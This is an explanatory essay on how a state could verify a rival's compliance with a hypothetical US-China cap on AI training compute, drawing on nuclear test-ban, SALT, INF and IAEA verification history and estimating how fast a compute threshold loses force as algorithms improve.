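# How much evidence a state needs before judging that a rival is complying with an AI agreement

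## What is a state judging when it asks whether a rival is complying?

In arms control, verification is the work one state does to find out whether another is keeping an agreement. Governments developed the practice for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, using satellites, data exchanges and inspectors. In the past few years, researchers have begun to ask how it might apply to artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the leading rivals in that field, and some scientists and company heads now want to slow the development of the most capable systems. A state that accepted such a limit would give something up, and it would want to know that its rival was giving up the same. It could never be certain of this, so it would have to decide how much confidence is enough.

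The verifying state is the one that checks compliance, and the inspected state is the one being checked. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be both.

### Why the limit would fall on compute

Proposals for AI agreements tend to limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run AI models. Limits on what models can do would be harder to verify, because nobody can yet determine a model's properties from its inner workings well enough to satisfy a suspicious outsider. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists judged current techniques inadequate for this. Training data and algorithms are also hard to track because people can easily copy and share them.

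The Board's case for compute rests mostly on the fact that chips are physical. Developers of the most capable models need chips, and the compute used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are big enough to find. A state can withhold chips, which it can hardly do with ideas, and it can measure how much they can compute. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

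A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but it typically manages perhaps 40% of that in a large training run. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 H100s for about 100 days. The chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly 40 megawatts throughout, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Newer chips do the same work in smaller numbers and with less electricity, but a run of this size still requires a building, a large power supply and weeks or months.

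Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations and that each side must declare every run above 10^25. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations breaks the agreement even if it is declared. A run of 3 × 10^25 breaks it only if the state hides the run. The duty to declare exists largely to protect the ceiling, since a state that knows about every run above a tenth of the forbidden size has a much better idea of where a forbidden one could be. This duty is harder to police than the ceiling because a run of 10^25 operations needs only 3,000 chips for 100 days, a tenth as many as a run at the ceiling would need.

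A count of operations is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, which are what people worry about, because better training methods get more ability out of the same count. Some people therefore propose other limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants an outside evaluator inside each lab, with checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. About two dozen researchers propose that, for about ten years, factories make only chips that can run existing models and are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday,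 describe the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Even with all this, a verifying state would probably still need to track compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research needs a verified account of how developers use their chips, even a restriction that never mentions compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally. A cheat can do whatever the rule forbids on chips that nobody is watching. The same reasoning seems to apply to a perplexity limit, because testing the model that a rival hands over would not reveal whether it has kept back another that breaks the limit.

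### Monitoring, verification and judgement

People use "verification" loosely for everything from taking a satellite picture to accusing a rival of cheating, which covers three separate activities. Monitoring is the collection of data. Some data come from national technical means, which are the satellites, signals interception and other methods a state can use without the rival's help. Other data come from inspections and from the inspected state's own declaration of its chips, its data centers and their use. Verification, in the strict sense, compares the data with the agreement's rules. The compliance judgement is a government's decision to treat the rival as compliant, or to stop doing so.

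Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, divides the process into more steps and calls all of it "verification", but makes the same main distinction. Monitoring and analysis produce findings that are still somewhat uncertain. Political leaders then have to decide whether those findings amount to compliance, which Woolf calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

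Monitoring a data center under the 10^26 agreement might lead the verifying state's analysts to estimate, from satellite images of its cooling equipment and power lines, that it holds 30,000 H100-equivalents (units of chip capacity equal to one H100) and ran near full load for 100 days. The inspected state has declared a single training run there, of 6 × 10^25 operations, and says the remaining capacity served customers of existing models. Verification compares this declaration with the analysts' estimate. The site could have performed about 10^26 training operations in that time, so the declaration is consistent with the estimate. A run right at the ceiling would also be consistent, and if the analysts' chip count is 20% too low, so would a run somewhat above it. Further study of the same images will not determine which of these happened. The verifying government must then judge whether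 to accept the declaration, ask for more information or make an accusation. Its judgement will also depend on what the rival would gain from the extra operations, how the rival has behaved before and what an accusation would set off.

Sometimes a government judges compliance without verifying it. The 2002 Moscow Treaty committed the United States and Russia to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. Both were still collecting plenty of data under START, an older treaty. But the Moscow Treaty contained no agreed definition of the warheads it limited and required nothing before that date, so, as Woolf explains, neither side could verify the other's compliance. The Bush administration was not worried by this, and Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the terms. That may be a reasonable judgement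 about a state making cuts it wanted to make anyway, but it is much harder to justify when the rival would gain from exceeding the limit, as either side might in AI.

Separating verification from general curiosity also narrows what the verifying state can reasonably ask to see. Woolf distinguishes the information intelligence services would like from the more specific information a treaty calls for. To verify compliance with the 10^26 agreement, the state needs to know how many operations a run took, but not what the model is for or how the engineers built it.

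### Missed violations and false alarms

Woolf writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable". Some doubt, or residual uncertainty, always remains after all the agreed checks. A government may therefore miss a violation and go on treating a cheating rival as compliant, or it may act on a false alarm, an apparent sign of violation by a state that is complying.

If the verifying state misses a violation, it keeps its own training below 10^26 operations while the rival exceeds that limit and gains a model that the verifying state has denied itself. How much this matters depends on the size of the breach and the length of the head start, since a state that finds out late is already behind when it begins its own training run of several months. This is why Washington's standards for judging nuclear treaties, "adequate" and later "effective" verification, both focused on detecting militarily significant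 violations (breaches large enough to change the balance of power if unanswered) in time to respond. Smaller breaches matter too. Reagan administration officials argued that the United States would suffer politically if the Soviet Union appeared to break treaties at will, even where the breach carried no military risk.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the state responds to it. Woolf describes several possible responses. A state can raise its concern through diplomats or in a forum that the treaty provides, change its own forces to offset the suspected gain, or, in the extreme, abrogate the treaty. Abrogating over a false alarm destroys an agreement that was working and frees both sides to train AI without limit, which brings about the race the verifying state was trying to avoid. Milder responses also do damage, because the inspected state may have to open a site and expose secrets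 it had every right to keep in order to clear itself. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state complies partly in the expectation of better treatment than a cheat would get, and it has less reason to comply if it expects an accusation either way.

A small calculation shows how these costs bear on the judgement. Let p be the probability, as the government sees it, that the rival is cheating. Let M be the cost of missing a real violation and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the government treats the rival as compliant, its expected cost is pM. If it acts against the rival, its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Acting is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which is to say when

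p > F / (F + M).

A government should act once it sees a 10% chance of cheating if a missed violation would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, but it should wait until it is 90% sure if the false alarm would be nine times as bad.

Nobody will know M or F precisely, and the calculation lumps every possible response together as "acting". Quietly questioning the other side does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so slight evidence is enough to justify it, while withdrawal requires much stronger evidence. Better monitoring can reduce both missed violations and false accusations. Without it, a government can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If it treats every unexplained month of heavy power use as a violation, for example, it will miss very few violations but will often accuse a rival that is complying.

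### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement in force limits the compute any state may use to train AI. The 10^26 bargain is hypothetical, and the United States and China have so far only arranged to talk.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States on 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House fact sheet matches this account apart from the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said that the two sides would share testing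 methods and use the channel for direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel carries only what a state decides to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

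The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

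TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to settle which operations count as major. So there is no published rule to compare data with. It is also hard to see what data could show an outsider whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it. Each government may still judge the other's compliance, but for now it would have to base that judgment on motives, much as Rumsfeld did.

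The United States restricts Chinese access to compute through unilateral export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. China has made no commitments under these controls and does not have to declare anything. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, AI chips came up neither in Trump's opening remarks at Shenzhen nor in China's readout.

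On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It provides for technical controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these limits compute, and the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks argued that nobody could ever show that a company had violated the accord's wording, because the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the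 controls. The French-led declaration of November, which Canada, Japan and several AI companies joined, is also non-binding and covers risk management and information sharing, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*.

A compute treaty does not look close. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope at present that Washington and Beijing will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In an Indian Express interview about the new dialogue, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao said the practical places to start are incident notification, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by criminals and other non-state groups. Zhao expects wider cooperation to remain difficult because AI safety is closely tied to competition over chips,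 computing power and advanced models.

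## How have governments defined enough verification for nuclear arms?

In early 1963, negotiations between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests stalled over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three visits and the United States wanted seven. For later treaties, American governments described in words rather than numbers what a good enough verification system had to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses numbers, in kilograms and months, but its most important judgement is not numerical.

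### Three inspections or seven

The dispute was about underground explosions. Monitors could detect most other tests from far away, but at that distance the only sign of a well-buried explosion is its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. Seismologists could tell many of the explosions and earthquakes apart, but some events always remained unidentified, and the West wanted to inspect a sample of those on site.

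In 1958 experts from the American and Soviet sides met in Geneva and designed a network of up to 170 monitoring posts. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the designers expected the network to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Soviet experts estimated that about 20 events of that size would remain unidentified each year, while American experts estimated 100. In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting a fixed share of the unidentified events, which it estimated would require about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales give the share as 30%, while Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, give it as 20%.

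The United States then reduced its request to between 8 and 10 inspections in late 1962 and to 7 by the following spring. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Better data explains part of the drop. In 1962 seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from 600 a year to 170. In March 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), officials told Congress that distant instruments could definitely identify 20 of the 170 as earthquakes and would find some sign of an earthquake in 75 more. That left 75 unidentified. Geography and intelligence would make some of these less suspicious, and on this basis the administration proposed seven inspections.

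Science contributed only the figure of 75 events to the American number. Seismology could not determine how many of those events to visit. Seven random visits would reach any particular event about 9% of the time, and three would reach it 4% of the time. Intelligence would improve both odds by steering inspectors towards the likelier sites. Deciding whether the better odds would deter Soviet leaders where the worse ones would not required a judgment about those leaders.

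Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much verification was enough. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued at a White House meeting on 18 February 1963 that there were about 60 suspicious events a year and that 6, or 8 to 10, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). John McCone, who ran the CIA, wrote a rebuttal. He thought the Soviets could spread a series of tests over several locations, escape detection and still learn something useful about weapons.

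The number of inspections Moscow would accept had even less to do with earthquakes. Soviet negotiators had said since 1959 that political considerations should determine it. In January 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he had accepted two or three visits a year only for the sake of agreement. The official publication of Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes this reply. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford cite, Khrushchev said he wanted no inspectors at all because they would have found out how weak the Soviet position was.

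There was also confusion over how many inspections the United States would accept. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said that two to four might be enough, but Dean told Kennedy that the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev may therefore have thought he was accepting an American number, while Washington took his offer as a low bid. The American editor Norman Cousins later heard from a Soviet contact that Moscow's leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned them down, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

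In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered a compromise of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*), but it did not help. A Western message to Khrushchev, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, attributed the gap between three and seven inspections a year to "two different lines of reasoning". That seems right, since the West was choosing a sample big enough to deter violations, while Moscow was deciding how large a concession to make.

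Some in Washington thought even seven inspections were too few. Senator Thomas Dodd objected that the proposed system was no guarantee against cheating, and said all other considerations must be subordinate to that fact. McNamara thought the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban would have had enough support in Congress even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

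In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty had no verification provisions, since each side could watch the air, the sea and space with its own monitoring systems, known as national technical means. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Seismology improved quickly. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level Washington wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. A government that judges a treaty by its current instruments can reject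 an agreement it could soon have verified.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, and would do so in time for the United States to respond. *The politics of verification* gives this definition. It is a chapter of a 1985 book that the physicist Allan Krass wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

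Monitors did not have to catch every violation, because both sides already had so many weapons that a few more would hardly matter. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, told the Senate that the Soviets would face a "double bind" if they cheated. Cheating small enough to escape notice would bring no military gain worth the political risk, and the United States would detect any cheating large enough to matter in time to respond.

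Brown's argument works only if a violation becomes easy to detect before it becomes important. That is plausible for missile silos but harder to defend for nuclear material. Under one proposal described in the same chapter, a ban on producing bomb material would count as adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to more than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. This was cautious relative to the arsenals of the time. But 1% of the stockpile a year came to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of plutonium, and Krass calculates that 1% of the bomb material in the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown himself remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

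Other critics wanted to catch every breach, however small. They argued that a state's conduct in small matters shows whether it can be trusted in large ones, and that a rival may break minor rules to test whether anyone will object. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also criticized the monitoring itself. American satellites concentrated on a few important areas of the Soviet Union and could miss a forbidden project elsewhere for months. Nobody had known to look at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, so the United States took about 18 months to notice a large radar there, which it considered a violation of the treaty on missile defenses.

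The radar is a weaker example than Dewey suggests. It was still unfinished when the Americans found it, so the warning came late, but not clearly too late to respond. Dewey's more damaging point is that Moscow faced almost no consequences for its violations, even after Washington had detected them. Woolf reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought the United States would lack either the means or the will to respond. If they were right, better monitoring would not have helped much.

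The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which was also supposed to catch breaches that mattered only politically. Eugene Rostow, who headed its arms control agency, kept the old requirement to detect real military threats in time and added that treaty provisions should leave less room for ambiguous situations. In practice, this meant clearer rules and more on-site inspectors.

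### Nitze's test

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, was the first major test of the new standard. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who had advised Reagan, defended the treaty before the Senate in 1988. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit of the violation. Woolf quotes Nitze as promising "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States detecting some sign of it.

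When the Reagan administration needed votes for its own treaty, it adopted a standard very close to the one it had criticised. In 2011 Woolf described an "effectively verifiable" treaty in nearly the same terms that officials had used for an "adequately verifiable" one in the 1970s.

Between SALT and the INF Treaty, the access each side gave the other changed far more than the standard for verification. SALT relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the INF Treaty, the two countries exchanged detailed data, notified each other when they moved or destroyed missiles, and let inspectors into the bases that had housed them. Each also accepted a permanent monitoring post outside one of its missile assembly plants. The total ban made ambiguity rarer too, because a single missile of the forbidden type was a violation and nobody had to count them.

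Under Nitze's wording, a state must detect a breach before the rival has got what it wanted from it, and becoming certain later is no use. The deadline also depends on how quickly the verifying state can react. Even with the same satellites, a state with a missile factory standing ready has longer to detect a breach than one that would have to build the factory first.

### Should every breach count?

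Krass had already argued that no standard stricter than the timely detection of militarily significant violations could last, and SIPRI's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, calls it the only workable one. A system that treats every breach as equally serious has to watch more things more closely, so it raises more false alarms, and each one strains relations that were already bad. Krass pointed out that three administrations had reported excellent Soviet compliance with SALT, and that Reagan's had then emphatically rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

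Krass was most critical of people who demanded proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating at all. Their favourite saying was that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. Even if inspectors find no violations, they cannot prove that none exist.

More inspection may not produce more trust. Krass describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When the students then had to choose which worker needed closer watching, nearly all of them chose the one they had already been watching, suspecting that this worker had performed only because of the supervision. Students supervising workers are in a very different position from nuclear powers, but a government might reason the same way about a rival that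 complies under heavy inspection.

The first problem with Krass's position is that governments disagree about what is militarily significant. A hundred extra warheads on the other side don't matter to someone who thinks nuclear weapons serve only to deter a nuclear attack, but they do matter to someone who thinks a visible lead gives a state political leverage. Krass himself said that arguments about verification were often arguments about military doctrine. He sensibly wanted to debate doctrine openly, but his standard does not settle how much verification is enough until that debate is resolved.

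The other problem with Krass's argument is that a state can notice a small breach without treating it as a large one. Krass himself wanted a standing commission of experts to clear up ambiguities and technical violations before anyone made an accusation, and the commission could discuss small breaches only if someone had detected them. The demand to detect them is therefore more reasonable than he allowed, provided that states ask about a breach before they accuse anyone. His argument is much stronger against making the whole treaty depend on detecting small breaches.

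Krass was also too pessimistic about inspections. He expected even the routine monitoring of declared sites to be "slow in coming", but the INF Treaty provided for it within three years.

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studied decades of test-ban negotiations for *The Politics of Verification* (1999), found that politics determines what counts as adequate verification, within limits set by the available instruments. SALT, for example, restricted missile launchers instead of warheads because, as Dewey explains, satellites could in theory count launchers, while nobody could count warheads without the inspections that Moscow refused. These limits still leave a lot of room for political judgment. Engineers can calculate the chance that a given network of seismographs will detect an explosion of a given size, but they cannot determine how high that chance should be. Krass notes that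 the state doing the checking might insist on 90%, while 30% might be enough to deter a state thinking of cheating.

Harold Brown summed up the political side when a senator objected to the word "adequately." The senator asked how Brown's wife would feel if he told her that he had been adequately faithful. Brown said that, as with the treaty, it would depend on the alternative.

### The IAEA's kilograms and months

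Most of the states the IAEA inspects have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and the agency checks that they are not diverting material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. Its standard is based on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. The agency also sets a "timeliness goal" for how soon inspectors should be able to detect that such a quantity has gone missing.

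| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines roughly reflect how much work remains before the material could go into a weapon. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in a week or so, but it would have to enrich low-enriched uranium further, which might take most of a year. When the agency plans how many items to measure, it conventionally aims for a 90% chance of detecting a missing significant quantity where it wants high assurance and a 20% chance where it accepts low assurance. It also tries to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

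These figures are far stricter than anything in the superpower treaties. The tonne of plutonium a year that some experts were ready to overlook in a production ban equals 125 significant quantities. But the underlying idea is much the same as Nitze's. A few kilograms change nothing for a country with thousands of warheads but could give another country its first bomb, which would change a great deal. The smallest significant violation is therefore one bomb's worth of material, and the time to respond is the time it takes to make the bomb. The IAEA can set this threshold in kilograms because it is fairly clear from physics how much material a bomb requires.

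The 8 kg figure still depends partly on judgement. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a competent designer needs much less plutonium than that and that the agency should lower its figure. The agency's goals can also be impossible to meet. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to use cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as the accounts.

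A more basic weakness emerged after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared weapons program while the IAEA checked the material that Iraq declared. Measuring declared plutonium, however carefully, cannot detect a plant that the state has kept secret.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can sign in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreement. It requires them to report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and it gives inspectors wider access at short notice. For a state with both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion covers undeclared as well as declared material.

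To reach the broader conclusion, analysts compare what the state has declared with inspection results, dust samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. They look for inconsistencies, such as a country importing more of some specialised material than its declared plants could use. If they have followed these up and found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the agency can draw the conclusion. It reviews the evidence every year.

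The broader conclusion is an expert judgement that a thorough search found nothing suspicious, and it is only as good as the search. Inspectors can calculate the chance of finding a missing item in a storeroom because they know how many items it should hold, but they have no such list for a whole country and so cannot attach a detection probability to the conclusion. Krass's point about proving a negative still applies. The IAEA therefore reports that it has found no indications of a violation, and governments decide how much reassurance that gives them. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can check the state's declared material less intensively, because a secret bomb program would also need other plants, and the agency has seen no sign of them.

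### After New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, was the last treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's long-range nuclear forces. It provided for up to 18 inspections a year by each side and regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready.

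"Effective verification" and Nitze's test still exist as standards, but the United States and Russia no longer have a treaty on long-range nuclear forces to apply them to. Although both still have satellites, they have lost the declarations they compared with the images, the inspections that settled doubtful cases and the treaty's ban on interfering with each other's monitoring. Each can estimate the other's forces but cannot judge compliance without an agreed limit. The IAEA's goals and its broader conclusion do not depend on New START, and the agency still uses them.

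China was never a party to SALT, the INF Treaty or New START. As an established nuclear power, it has also never had to satisfy the IAEA that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on a verification standard for AI without having applied one to each other's nuclear arsenals.

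## How large a breach of a compute limit must be caught, and how early?

By Nitze's test, verification is good enough if a state can detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the rival its benefit. To apply the test to the 10^26 agreement, a verifying state has to decide how many extra operations would matter and how soon a rival could perform them. How soon is fairly easy to calculate from the number of chips. How many is harder to decide because engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a limit that seems safe at signing may be much too loose a year or two later.

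### From chips to operations

The size of a training run is a simple product:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

An H100's top speed is about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization, meaning that each chip achieves 40% of its top speed in practice, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. In 90 days they perform about 3 × 10^25, which is three times the level at which the two rivals must declare a run but less than a third of the 10^26 ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days and 100,000 H100s about 29 days.

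The treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, and the H100's 10^15 operations per second is its speed with 16-bit numbers. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, while the new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. A verifying state that guessed the wrong precision would misjudge the size of a run by the same factor.

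### How big a lead a breach would buy

The rate at which training methods improve can be used to convert extra operations into time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. It then estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods throughout. It attributed the rest of the industry's progress to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This is very uncertain because the three families gave different results, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

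Suppose that one state trains at the ceiling while its rival secretly uses r times as many operations, with equally good methods. The complying state can match the rival's model without breaking the limit once its own methods have become r times as efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes ln r / ln 6 years. The complying state would need about five weeks to make up a 20% overrun, nearly five months to match a run at twice the ceiling, and 15 months to match one at ten times the ceiling.

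Progress under a ceiling would be slower than it is now, so a month under a ceiling would bring less progress than a month in the usual estimates of the gap between the United States and China. At the pace Ho and colleagues observed without a ceiling, twice the compute was worth about two and a half months of progress, and ten times the compute about eight. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. On these figures, a secret Chinese run at twice the ceiling would close more than a third of the gap, and one at ten times the ceiling would close all of it.

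Whether such a change is militarily significant is a political judgement, as it was for warheads. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer. A government could reasonably accept the risk of missing a 20% overrun, since the advantage from it would last only weeks, but it could hardly accept that risk for a tenfold overrun.

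The calculation also assumes that the lead fades, but it might grow instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase comes from AI helping with the research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If an oversized run produced a model that was much better at AI research, the cheating state's methods would improve faster than its rival's. A fairly small breach could then matter a great deal, and the verifying state would have trouble predicting which one.

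### How a fixed threshold ages

If methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that required 10^26 operations when the rivals signed requires about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The same 10,000 chips can then reach it in 48 days instead of 290. After about 15 months it requires 10^25, and a state can train such a model without declaring anything. Reaching that point would take about two years with threefold yearly gains and about nine months with twentyfold gains.

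The ceiling also becomes less restrictive over time. A year after signing, a run of exactly 10^26 operations yields a model that would have required 6 × 10^26 at signing. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models have been gaining 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that they would still gain about 0.3 if nobody increased training compute. A fixed ceiling would therefore slow progress by a little less than half.

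Recent evidence suggests that the effect of methods may be even larger. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A 10^26 ceiling would have permitted all of these models, and Anthropic would at most have had to declare them.

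Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that outsiders had generally assumed the company used more compute than it did, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A few days earlier, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Some models may well be that large. But if well-informed Americans can misjudge an American company's training runs, a foreign government watching a secretive rival should expect to do worse.

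The user who started the LessWrong discussion, backslashN, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic was describing most of its models, so its strongest may have used more. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods have since become about three times as efficient, training its equal today would still take about 10^26. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but a compute limit can indeed still cover the strongest models after weaker ones no longer need enough compute to reach it. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate, though, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a tenth of that in 15 months.

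Small secret runs may also benefit less than these calculations suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help a great deal in large training runs but very little in small ones. Ho and colleagues lack the data to test for this, so they assume the same rate of improvement at every size. If the gains are concentrated in the largest runs, a state trying to match a 10^26 model with a sixth of the compute will fall somewhat short.

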